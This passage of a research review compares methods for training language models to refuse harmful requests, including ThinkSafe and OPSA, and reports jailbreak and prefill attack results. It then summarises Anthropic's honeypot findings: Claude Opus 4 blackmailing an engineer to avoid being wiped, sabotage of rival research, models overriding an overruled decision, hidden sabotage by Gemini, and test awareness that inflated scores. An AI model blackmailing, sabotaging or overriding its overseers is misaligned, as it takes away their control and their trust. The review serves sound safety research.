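| Student | Before training | Usual long | Improved long | Short | Template | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 63.3% | 38.0% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 63.3% |
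| DeepSeek 8B | 60.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.0% | 58.0% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 52.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 26.7% |

Each attack used only 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Short reasoning and checklists did about as well as improved long reasoning, and far better than the usual long reasoning. A model can't weigh a difficult case with a checklist, so careful deliberation probably didn't make these students safer. A student may only need to identify the harm and commit to a decision before it answers. But the tests used plainly harmful questions, and longer reasoning might matter more when the right answer is unclear.

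The last column is weaker evidence that some reasoning is necessary, because its examples also replaced varied text with a single refusal, and fixed refusals had already done worse than varied replies in models that don't reason. When a student trained this way failed to recognise a request as harmful, it could return to its normal reasoning and answer. Qwen3 14B was the exception on safety, but its score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

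Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by deleting the reasoning from STAR-1 but keeping its varied answers. Without the reasoning, the average harmful-response rate rose from 7% to 26% for three DeepSeek reasoning models but fell from 7% to 3% for three ordinary chat models. The benefit of safety reasoning therefore seems to depend on whether the student already reasons before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang's students were all ordinary chat models, so some of them might have been safer if they had copied only the teachers' answers.

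## Self-written against teacher-written safety responses

Student models trained on a teacher model's safety reasoning often became safer but worse at maths or programming, a loss researchers call the safety tax. One suspected cause is that the teacher writes differently from the student, so training on the teacher's text changes how the student responds to harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If so, a model should lose less of its other abilities when trained on safe responses it wrote itself.

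A developer can take safety responses from a larger teacher model, as SafeChain and STAR-1 do, or have the model being trained write its own. That model can write a fixed set before safety training begins, or it can write new responses throughout the training, which makes the training on-policy. A fixed set gradually goes out of date because each update changes how the model writes.

### Drawing out a model's own refusals

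A model that complies with most harmful requests produces few safe responses to learn from. *ThinkSafe* therefore adds an instruction to each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The researchers suspected that reasoning models often recognise harm even when they comply. If the instruction comes before the neighbour's wifi request, for example, a model might reason that the network belongs to someone else and then decline.

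Harmless prompts get no instruction, so the model answers them as usual. The researchers discard any response that Llama Guard labels unsafe, then train the model on the prompts and remaining responses without the instruction, so that it learns to refuse without being told to. Meta had used much the same method to make refusals for Llama 2, but ThinkSafe's examples also contain the model's reasoning.

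Most of the improvement comes from the instruction. When the researchers left it out, they used SafeChain's filter, which keeps a prompt only if all five sampled responses are safe. A request that the model answers safely 20% of the time has a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵) of passing, compared with 77% for one it answers safely 95% of the time. The resulting data therefore mostly covered requests the model already handled well, and Qwen3 8B was slightly less safe after training on it. The wording of the instruction also mattered. Asking Qwen3 0.6B to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing gave worse results than just telling it to refuse.

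The method relies on the model's existing ability to identify what it should refuse. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, applied it to a subject where that ability is less certain. They wanted Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. With one attempt per prompt, the model failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.9% of prompts. In the original ThinkSafe experiment, the filter had discarded only 0.2% of the same model's responses to harmful prompts, although the two filters applied different tests. Retrying with stronger instructions cut the failure rate to 0.2%. Without the retries, the hardest prompts would have dropped out of the training data unnoticed.

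### Why a model's own responses change it least

*ThinkSafe* includes a short proof about which safe responses are closest to what a model already writes. Let p be the probabilities that the original model gives to every possible response to a prompt, and let α be the total probability of the responses that the guard accepts. Dividing the accepted responses' probabilities by α makes them add up to 1, and the result is p⁺. Sampling from the model and throwing away the unsafe responses produces exactly this distribution. For any set of training responses r that the guard accepts,

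KL(r‖p) = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺)

The KL divergence here is calculated over whole responses instead of single tokens. The proof replaces p with α · p⁺ inside the logarithm, which splits it into these two terms. The first term doesn't depend on who writes the responses. The second is zero only if r equals p⁺, so the model's own filtered responses require the smallest change.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to the wifi request:

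| Response | Original model (p) | Own responses, filtered (p⁺) | Teacher (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an app (unsafe) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| A: refuses flatly | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B: explains why not and suggests asking the neighbour | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The safe responses have a total probability of 0.20, so the unavoidable cost is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The model's own responses add nothing to this. The teacher prefers B three to one, which adds

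0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.75) + 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 0.55

for a total of 2.16.

ThinkSafe's refusals aren't quite the optimum, because the instruction can change which safe response the model prefers. If the instruction made A and B equally likely, the refusals would be about 0.14 further from the original model than the optimum. That is less than the teacher's 0.55, but a teacher that shared the model's preferences would be closer still. The researchers therefore prove only that ThinkSafe's data is closer to the original model if the teacher's extra distance, averaged over harmless and harmful prompts, is larger than the extra distance caused by the instruction. Harmless prompts favour ThinkSafe, since the model answers them without an instruction.

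This doesn't prove that self-written responses make a model safer. The calculation treats A and B as equally good because the guard accepts both. It penalises the teacher only for preferring B, which the model seldom gives, even though B may be the better answer. The lemma describes the training data, and a model can learn from that data imperfectly or behave differently on other prompts. The researchers also note that the divergence alone doesn't determine how well a model reasons after training. A small change might even make the safety training less persistent, because later fine-tuning would have less to undo, but *ThinkSafe* did not test this.

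### Results on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models

The researchers trained models on SafeChain's prompts with self-written responses, and compared them with models trained on the SafeChain and STAR-1 datasets. Their "safety average" is the mean of the harmful-response rates on HarmBench (another collection of harmful requests), StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions, so lower is better. The reasoning average is the mean accuracy on four maths and science tests.

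| Model and measure | Original | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, safety average | 48.2% | 45.3% | 41.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, reasoning | 45.0% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, safety average | 22.6% | 31.6% | 20.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 74.5% | 73.9% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, safety average | 19.6% | 29.4% | 15.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 76.1% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
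| DeepSeek 8B, safety average | 39.1% | 33.7% | 13.6% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek 8B, reasoning | 67.7% | 64.1% | 64.5% | 67.6% |

On Qwen3, ThinkSafe had by far the best safety average at every size, with little or no loss of reasoning ability. Safety training didn't always reduce reasoning ability, however, since all three kinds of data raised Qwen3 8B's reasoning score.

SafeChain training made the larger Qwen3 models less safe. On StrongREJECT, it raised the 4B model's harmful-response rate from 8.3% to 41.2%, whereas ThinkSafe cut it to 0.3%. SafeChain also raised the rates of the 8B, 14B and 32B models from about 5% or less to between 39% and 47%. Jiang and colleagues had measured a rate of 45% for SafeChain's teacher on the same benchmark, so the students seem to have picked up their teacher's weaknesses even though each response they trained on was safe.

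This comparison favours ThinkSafe, because SafeChain's teacher had no instruction to refuse. In a fairer test, Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek 1.5B both wrote responses with the refusal instruction, and each model then trained on the other's. DeepSeek's safety average improved by 14.3 points with responses from Qwen3, the safer model, compared with 8.0 points with its own. But both models got worse at reasoning after training on the other's responses, and Qwen3 lost 22.6 points. Self-written data therefore protected reasoning in this test.

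Later tests also make the safety advantage look less certain. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared STAR-1 and ThinkSafe on three models and four safety benchmarks. STAR-1 produced more safe responses than ThinkSafe on Qwen3 1.7B (88% to 79%) and DeepSeek 7B (92% to 70%), and the two were level on Qwen3 4B. But models trained on STAR-1 refused 13% to 29% of harmless questions, compared with 3% to 4% after ThinkSafe. A developer could get some of STAR-1's advantage by making a model refuse more.

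Harmless examples have a large effect on this balance, whoever writes the refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B only on its own refusals of political requests, using the version with retries. Its average harmful-response rate on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose from 2% to 74%. In another comparison, they trained on single-attempt refusals and 5,000 harmless examples. Over-refusal was 15.2% when the harmless answers came from SafeChain and 5.2% when they came from Qwen3. They had checked that Qwen3's answers complied but had not checked SafeChain's, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

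### The cost to reasoning ability

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested more directly whether unfamiliar text damages reasoning. They had a model rewrite existing reasoning and answers in its own words, instead of asking it for new refusals, and then trained it on the rewritten examples. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or included comments on the rewriting task, they kept the original text.

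The model was s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Before safety training, it scored 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The researchers used three datasets of about 1,000 examples each: STAR-1; DirectRefusal, which has the same short reasoning and a direct refusal in every example; and R1-ACT, which has reasoning in three set steps.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten |
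|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning ability for the two datasets that follow a fixed pattern, with little loss of safety. For STAR-1, it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost by training on the original examples, so unfamiliar wording can't explain most of the damage. Training for five epochs almost entirely on refusals could be part of the reason, but the experiment didn't separate this from other causes.

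The researchers also trained models on 100, 300 and 600 DirectRefusal examples and compared each model's answers to maths problems with the original model's. With more examples, the answers became less similar and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the number at 600 but rewrote more of the examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two experiments give different figures for 600 unrewritten examples, 16.4% and 29.0%, but in both, accuracy was lower with more unrewritten examples.

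This is evidence that more outside data can do more damage, although DirectRefusal is an extreme case. Its examples teach a model to stop thinking almost immediately, which would hurt its maths no matter who wrote them. A fairer test would compare increasing amounts of a teacher's varied reasoning with equal numbers of self-written examples.

*ThinkSafe* reports a related measurement on more varied data, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Qwen3 1.7B's own safety responses had a perplexity of 1.55 under that model, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1's. Training on STAR-1 still left the model's reasoning average almost unchanged, at 65.0%, so unfamiliar text doesn't always damage reasoning.

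Training a model to refuse takes very little data. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from each dataset, and its share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%. Ten examples from STAR-1 worked as well as 1,000. The researchers conclude that training mostly activated knowledge the model already had.

But the models trained on ten examples were poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With ten STAR-1 examples, the model answered only 30% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 49% after training on 1,000. With R1-ACT, it answered 44% after training on ten examples and 81% after training on 959. All ten R1-ACT examples were harmful, whereas the full dataset also contained harmless requests and reasoning about why they were acceptable. In these tests, the extra data mainly helped the models answer more harmless requests.

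### Fresh responses during training

A fixed set of self-written responses can still be a poor match for the model later in training. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new responses, but it was slower and no safer in *ThinkSafe*'s comparison. *ThinkSafe* tested GRPO, a method in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how their scores compare, on Qwen3 0.6B, using Llama Guard to score safety. GRPO took 21.3 hours, while ThinkSafe took 3.05 hours, including the time to write its data. GRPO averaged 37.0% on the safety measure, where lower is safer, and ThinkSafe averaged 29.7%. GRPO did slightly better on reasoning, at 45.7% to 44.0%.

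On-policy self-distillation provides a signal at every token, while a single score for a whole response gives little information about which words to change. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted self-distillation to safety as OPSA in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*.

OPSA uses two copies of the same model. The student responds to a harmful prompt without any instruction. A frozen copy, which acts as the teacher, receives the prompt with an instruction to refuse, followed by the response the student has written so far. At each position, both copies predict the next token, and training reduces the KL divergence between their predictions:

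Loss = Σₜ KL(teacher's prediction at token t ‖ student's prediction at token t)

In their main experiments, the researchers average this divergence with the one in the opposite direction.

For the wifi request, suppose the student's first word is "Sure" with probability 0.9 and "Sorry" with probability 0.1, while the instructed teacher gives "Sure" 0.1 and "Sorry" 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76, so training pushes the student strongly to change this word. Where the two copies already agree, training changes little. On harmless prompts, the teacher's instruction is instead to answer helpfully without disclaimers.

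The refusal instruction has to change the teacher's behaviour, or the student has nothing to learn. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe response into a safe one. The most effective instruction forbids even an educational version of the answer and requires a brief refusal. They then tested three of the candidates by training on small datasets. With a weak instruction that changed 11% of Qwen3 0.6B's responses, the trained model still gave harmful responses to 73% of HarmBench's prompts. With the most effective instruction, which changed 77.5%, it gave harmful responses to 5%.

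Fu and colleagues report no corresponding increase in over-refusal, but in their averages for that model, refusals of harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style rose from 0.3% with the weak instruction to 23.5% with the winning one.

### How much OPSA gained over ThinkSafe

The main experiment used SafeChain's prompts for both methods and updated all of each model's parameters. The figures for harmful responses are averages over three benchmarks, those for over-refusal over two, and those for reasoning over five tests of maths, science and programming. In each pair, the first figure is for ThinkSafe and the second for OPSA.

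| Model | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19.0%, 15.4% | 14.8%, 6.4% | 44.3%, 48.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.8%, 3.9% | 4.6%, 11.9% | 67.8%, 72.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.1%, 1.9% | 8.1%, 6.2% | 83.3%, 86.6% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 42.0%, 32.3% | 13.9%, 6.3% | 57.6%, 60.9% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 10.0%, 8.8% | 8.0%, 4.1% | 71.1%, 71.8% |

OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on reasoning for all five models and on harmful responses for four. Averaged over the models, it reduced harmful responses by 4.7 percentage points and raised reasoning by 3.0. Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to training on fresh responses, but OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in other ways. Its student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position, while ThinkSafe's model learns only from the one token in the text. OPSA also adds an instruction to answer harmless prompts helpfully,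 which might well explain much of the fall in over-refusal.

OPSA kept its advantage on smaller datasets. The researchers trained Qwen3 0.6B and DeepSeek 1.5B on 10% to 100% of SafeChain's 40,000 prompts, and OPSA had a better combined score for harm and over-refusal at every size. With 10% of the prompts, it led by 8.3 points on Qwen3 and 5.5 on DeepSeek. They then used only 8 to 128 harmful prompts, with one to ten times as many harmless ones. OPSA did better in all 24 combinations for Qwen3 and in 22 of 24 for DeepSeek. Like the experiment with ten examples, this suggests that the training signal can matter more than the number of prompts, though none of these tests measured persistence.

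The adaptive tests, in which an attacker changes the prompt or the start of the reply, had mixed results. These are average attack success rates over 159 kinds of harmful request for prefill attacks, which supply an unsafe opening, and for PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request:

| Model | Prefill, original | Prefill, ThinkSafe | Prefill, OPSA | PAIR, ThinkSafe | PAIR, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
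| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 53.2% | 14.3% | 3.6% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 18.0% | 20.5% |

OPSA protected every model better than ThinkSafe against prefill attacks, although ThinkSafe had already removed most of the vulnerability. OPSA did worse against PAIR on three of the five models and against human-written jailbreaks on both DeepSeek models. On DeepSeek 8B, the success rate of human-written jailbreaks was 10.8% with ThinkSafe and 20.9% with OPSA.

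A persistent attacker can succeed easily even when most attempts fail. On Qwen3 8B, human-written jailbreaks succeeded in 1.4% of attempts after ThinkSafe and 0.7% after OPSA. Yet at least one jailbreak worked for 90.6% of the harmful requests after ThinkSafe and for 61.6% after OPSA.

### Early corrections and token depth

Fu and colleagues had the original Qwen3 0.6B respond to 500 harmful prompts and measured the divergence between it and the instructed teacher at every position. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was largest at words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that begin a structured answer. OPSA brought the student closer to the teacher at these points than ThinkSafe did.

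The researchers regard this concentration as an advantage because training corrects the decision to comply and leaves the rest of the model's writing alone, but it may limit token depth. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would differ from the original model where the teacher does, which on these responses is mostly in the opening. Better benchmark scores could then come partly from the refusal-prefix shortcut.

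The prefill results are evidence against the shortcut as a full explanation. A model that had learned only to open with a refusal should fail when an attacker writes the opening, and OPSA's models rarely failed. But this attack acts near the beginning of the response, where OPSA's corrections are strongest, so the results don't show what the model would do hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer.

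Liu and colleagues found that the instructed teacher becomes less reliable deeper into a response. They had an untrained student begin a response to a harmful prompt and the teacher finish it. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher brought the response back to safety. Late in a harmful response, the teacher may therefore be passing on predictions that help continue it.

They also reversed the roles, with the teacher writing a safe beginning and the student continuing. Longer beginnings made the student's continuation safer. Training further into a response is therefore useful if the teacher can still correct it. Their method, EOPSA, limits the length of training responses and raises the limit only when the teacher can correct at least 75% of the student's responses at the new length. For Qwen3 1.7B, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens after 50 of the 200 training steps.

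To test the schedule on its own, Liu and colleagues compared it with fixed limits on Qwen3 1.7B, which began with 54.4% safe responses:

| Longest training response | Safe responses after training |
|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 80.3% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2% |
| 512 tokens | 85.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 82.8% |
| Adjusted during training | 86.1% |

Training on only the first 32 tokens produced about four fifths of the largest improvement. In a reasoning model, these tokens are the start of the chain of thought, so a small change there could redirect everything that follows.

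An even narrower version trained the model only at points where the teacher's most likely next word would turn the response towards checking for risk, such as "check" where the student had "make". This affected fewer than one token per two responses on average, yet 89.3% of the trained model's responses were safe. A model that starts to check for risk may well go on to reason properly about the request. But the benchmarks behind these figures grade complete responses, so a model that can recover late in a harmful answer scores no higher than one that only starts well.

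## Test-like scenarios against ethical advice in Claude's training

Most of the data described so far trains a model to respond to harmful requests. A model working through a company's email on its own can also do harm that nobody requested, and its safety data may contain no similar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* describes how Anthropic addressed this gap. It compares several amounts and kinds of synthetic data on the same tests, which makes it the most direct public evidence on whether such a problem needs more data or different data.

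### Blackmail and sabotage in Claude 4

In May 2025, Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment, which covered Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both models did badly on honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that give a model the chance to do something unethical to reach its goal. In one, the model's goal is to serve American interests, and it has access to a company's email. The emails show that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair.

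Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Models often noted the ethical problem before blackmailing. One wrote that blackmail was an "ethical gray area" but that the stakes justified it. Fortune (2025) stressed that the test was artificial because it gave the model survival-like objectives and denied it ethical options. Two other honeypots let a model sabotage a rival AI's research or frame someone for crimes.

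Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of their alignment training on a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class to find out whether Claude's training had encouraged this behaviour or merely failed to remove it. The misalignment rate (the share of honeypots in which the model took the unethical option) fell slightly and soon levelled off, so more data of the same kind probably would not have solved the problem.

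The researchers also changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI wasn't called Claude. They concluded that the old safety data, nearly all of it chat without tools, had not covered such situations. Without that guidance, the model continued the scenario like a dramatic story in which the AI behaved as AIs do in its pretraining text.

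### Correct behaviour in scenarios like the tests

The researchers first tried training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers sampled responses and used a model judge to remove any that took the unethical option. This left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens. Training Sonnet 4 on them only cut its average misalignment rate on the three honeypot tests from 22% to 15%.

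Filtering by scores from Anthropic's usual preference model worked even less well. The researchers suspect that this model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in these situations.

Next, they added an instruction to the system prompt while generating the responses and deleted it before training, much as Meta had done for Llama 2. The best instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and argue openly against unjust rules, but to leave the final decision to people. Training on these responses lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%. The judge had again removed any response that took the unethical option, so the two datasets differed in how the model explained and carried out its refusal. They repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results.

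Two published responses illustrate the difference, although they come from different scenarios. In the first, written without the instruction, Claude inspects fishing boats and faces a contest with a rival system called NeptunAI. Staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. Claude's response mostly discusses the rival's poor safety record and rejects sabotage in a sentence or two. In the second, written with the instruction, Claude could alter performance data to protect its position. It reasons that this would be falsification, notes that the measure is unfair, and plans to say so through proper channels.

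The formula in *ThinkSafe* suggests another reason why the first dataset achieved so little. If Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the training scenarios as often as in the tests, about 78% of its responses passed the filter, so the KL divergence between those responses and its usual ones was only

−ln 0.78 ≈ 0.25

compared with 1.61 in the earlier example, where only 20% passed. Most of the first dataset therefore probably showed Sonnet 4 doing what it would have done anyway. The instruction produced responses that it would not normally have written, which gave training more to change.

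Increasing the improved dataset from about 30 million to 85 million tokens reduced the misalignment rate further, to about 1%. More data therefore seems to have helped once the responses were good. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, because Kutasov and colleagues treat a difference between 1% and 2% in a related experiment as within the margin of error.

### Advice to people with ethical dilemmas

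The researchers worried that training on near-copies of a test could stop the blackmail without fixing the broader failure they believed it reflected. They therefore built a dataset called "difficult advice", in which Claude advises a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Claude has no tools in these conversations, and its own future is not at stake.

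In an example the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid is dealing with ransomware attacks. Staff must approve any automatic defence that would affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers exploit the delay. The rule dates from an incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%.

Claude declines to name a number, because operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should weigh the trade-offs. It asks what caused the earlier blackout and suggests letting reversible, low-impact defences run automatically while people approve the serious ones. It also asks whether faster approval might solve the problem without giving the automated system more authority.

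Three million tokens of this data had the same effect on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios:

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses that reason about values | 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
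| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

If the power-grid conversation is typical in length, at a little over 1,000 tokens, the advice dataset contained fewer than 3,000 conversations.

The advice-trained model also showed the least misaligned behaviour overall in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, ahead of models trained on either size of the test-like dataset. In these audits, one Claude model tests another in a wide range of situations, inventing the users, tools and tool outputs, and a model scores the transcripts. This result matters more than the tie on the honeypots because the researchers had not built the training scenarios to resemble the audit.

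After the advice training, a model in the Kyle scenario listed its options, including blackmailing Kyle and using the affair to discredit him. It chose to accept being wiped because the company's leaders had legitimately approved it. This is far generalisation in one important sense, since the model had learned to give advice in chat and then behaved better when it had to act.

However, the advice dataset was closer to the honeypots in subject matter than in format. To generate it, the researchers first told Claude they were worried about a model willing to take extreme action for its own interests, then asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The advice and the honeypots also both involve a conflict between a goal and a rule. An equally careful dataset about medical honesty, for instance, might not have reduced blackmail as much.

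### The final rewrite

The pipeline had six main steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompts.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompts.
5. Generate a first response, with a system-prompt instruction to follow the constitution.
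6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit better.

Sonnet 4 did this work instead of the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour the data was meant to prevent.

The prompt review was meant to make the conversations less artificial. Claude's simulated users often introduced themselves by name, gave too much background and wrote long, tidy messages, so the guidance was to make the messages closer to how people write. Some system prompts also described tools or knowledge that Claude could tell it didn't have, and Claude then spent its response disputing the premise. Leaving out the review raised the misalignment rate only to 2%, which the researchers consider within error.

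With advice, almost all of the benefit depended on the final rewrite. Without it, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The unrevised responses were probably not bad advice, since Claude had been told to follow the constitution when writing them. A similar instruction had been enough to bring the rate down to about 3% with test-like scenarios.

Bai and colleagues used revision to remove harmful content from replies. Here, the first response was usually harmless already, and the revision brought its reasoning and priorities closer to a particular document. But the experiment compares only misalignment rates and does not isolate which changes to the responses mattered. The rewritten responses may have contained better reasons, but they could also have been more specific, more cautious or longer.

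This ablation is the study's clearest result on the question of volume. The conversations covered the same dilemmas with and without the rewrite, but only the rewritten version had much effect. A developer who counted examples or topics would have considered the two datasets equivalent.

### Unused tools in reinforcement learning

Anthropic also found that changing the context of its existing safety prompts helped. Most safety prompts in its reinforcement learning consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these system prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable.

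For example, the neighbour's wifi request might now follow a description of a network-support company and a list of tools for searching files and sending email. None of the tools would help answer it, and a person would still be in the conversation. The right response would be the same as before.

The researchers trained a model built on Sonnet 4's base model with different mixtures of these prompts. Scores on the honeypots improved faster when the mixture included the augmented prompts, even though the training still contained no tasks in which the model acted by itself. The researchers call the gain small but significant in their results, but their introduction says the method substantially reduced misalignment. The more modest description fits the experiment, which measured faster improvement during training.

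A likely explanation is that safe behaviour had become tied to the look of an ordinary chat. If no safety example includes tools, a model may treat a prompt that lists them as a different kind of task, where its safety training doesn't apply. Adding irrelevant tools to the examples breaks that association. The method added new formats but no new kinds of harmful request, and still improved behaviour in agentic tests. However, the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have produced most of the gain.

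### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic's released models provide a less controlled comparison. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 trained on the test-like scenarios. Opus 4.5 trained on requests from users with dilemmas instead.

Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action in only two of about 52,000 honeypot runs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. But it said that it might be in a test much more often than earlier models did. It had already made such comments during training, in environments about high-stakes agentic behaviour. Anthropic did not fully establish why, but expected the cause to be related to safety training on behaviours similar to those in the tests.

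To find out how much this awareness mattered, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts. One prompt, for example, described the assistant as undergoing testing, and the other described it as talking to a user. The difference gives a direction v for "this is a test", and subtracting a multiple of v from the activity h at every token weakens the idea:

h′ = h − c · v

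Here c controls the strength. They tried several directions, some found by other methods, and tested the model again:

| Honeypots | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned | Misaligned with awareness weakened | Sonnet 4 misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar to training data | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

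On the scenarios closest to the training data, weakening the most effective direction linked to test awareness removed most of Sonnet 4.5's advantage over Sonnet 4. That was the worst result of many attempts, and most directions led to misaligned actions between 0% and 5% of the time. Weakening random directions never caused misaligned actions, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain the result. On research sabotage, most of the improvement remained even when test awareness was weaker. The training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour and also made it more likely to recognise a test.

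Haiku 4.5 had the same problem. In the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic says that test awareness "largely invalidated" its three honeypot scenarios. Willison quotes Anthropic's reason for withholding the full results: "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real extreme situations. Kutasov and colleagues count Haiku 4.5 as the first in an unbroken series of Claude models with a perfect score on the blackmail test, but for this model at least, test awareness makes that score weak evidence.

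Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that an early version mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training until the two were similar. Anthropic suspects that learning to consider why a user might ask something also led Opus 4.5 to consider testing as a reason. Training on ethical advice may therefore also make a model more likely to consider that it is being tested.

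However, awareness appeared to affect Opus 4.5's behaviour less. Weakening that awareness left two of the three honeypot results unchanged and slightly increased blackmail. The comparison is rough because the experiments on the two models used different directions and tests. Anthropic no longer treats these honeypots as its main evidence about this kind of misbehaviour.

The main evidence now comes from the automated audit. Across about 1,800 investigations, Opus 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was more than 60% lower than Opus 4.1's, an earlier model, and significantly lower than Haiku 4.5's. Kutasov and colleagues add that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. This is what one would expect if test-like data mainly extends coverage and training on ethical advice generalises further.

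But the two models also differed in size and in much of their other training, which for Opus 4.5 included documents about the constitution. Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the test-like scenarios, scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 on the audit. Those scenarios did not improve audit scores in the controlled experiments, so other changes probably produced much of that gain. Other changes could also have produced much of Opus 4.5's gain. The experiment that trained Sonnet 4 on different datasets is therefore better evidence for the advice data than the comparison between released models.

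Newer scenarios also reveal failures that the old honeypots missed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) placed models as research agents in a fictional AI laboratory. The team is about to train certain representations linked to introspection out of a model. The agent has already objected on welfare grounds, and the project lead has overruled it. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and the later Opus 4.6 did so in 13.

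Both told the team what they had done, unlike Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hid its sabotage in 11 runs. This openness is an improvement on blackmail, but the models still overrode a decision that belonged to people. The rates do not estimate ordinary behaviour, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and refined this scenario partly on Opus 4.5. The rates still suggest that the model had learned to object openly more reliably than to leave the final decision to people.

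### Do reasons matter more than actions?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in training data matter more than the actions. They use "reasons" to mean the explanation in the visible response, because these datasets, unlike those for deliberative alignment, contain no separate chain of thought.

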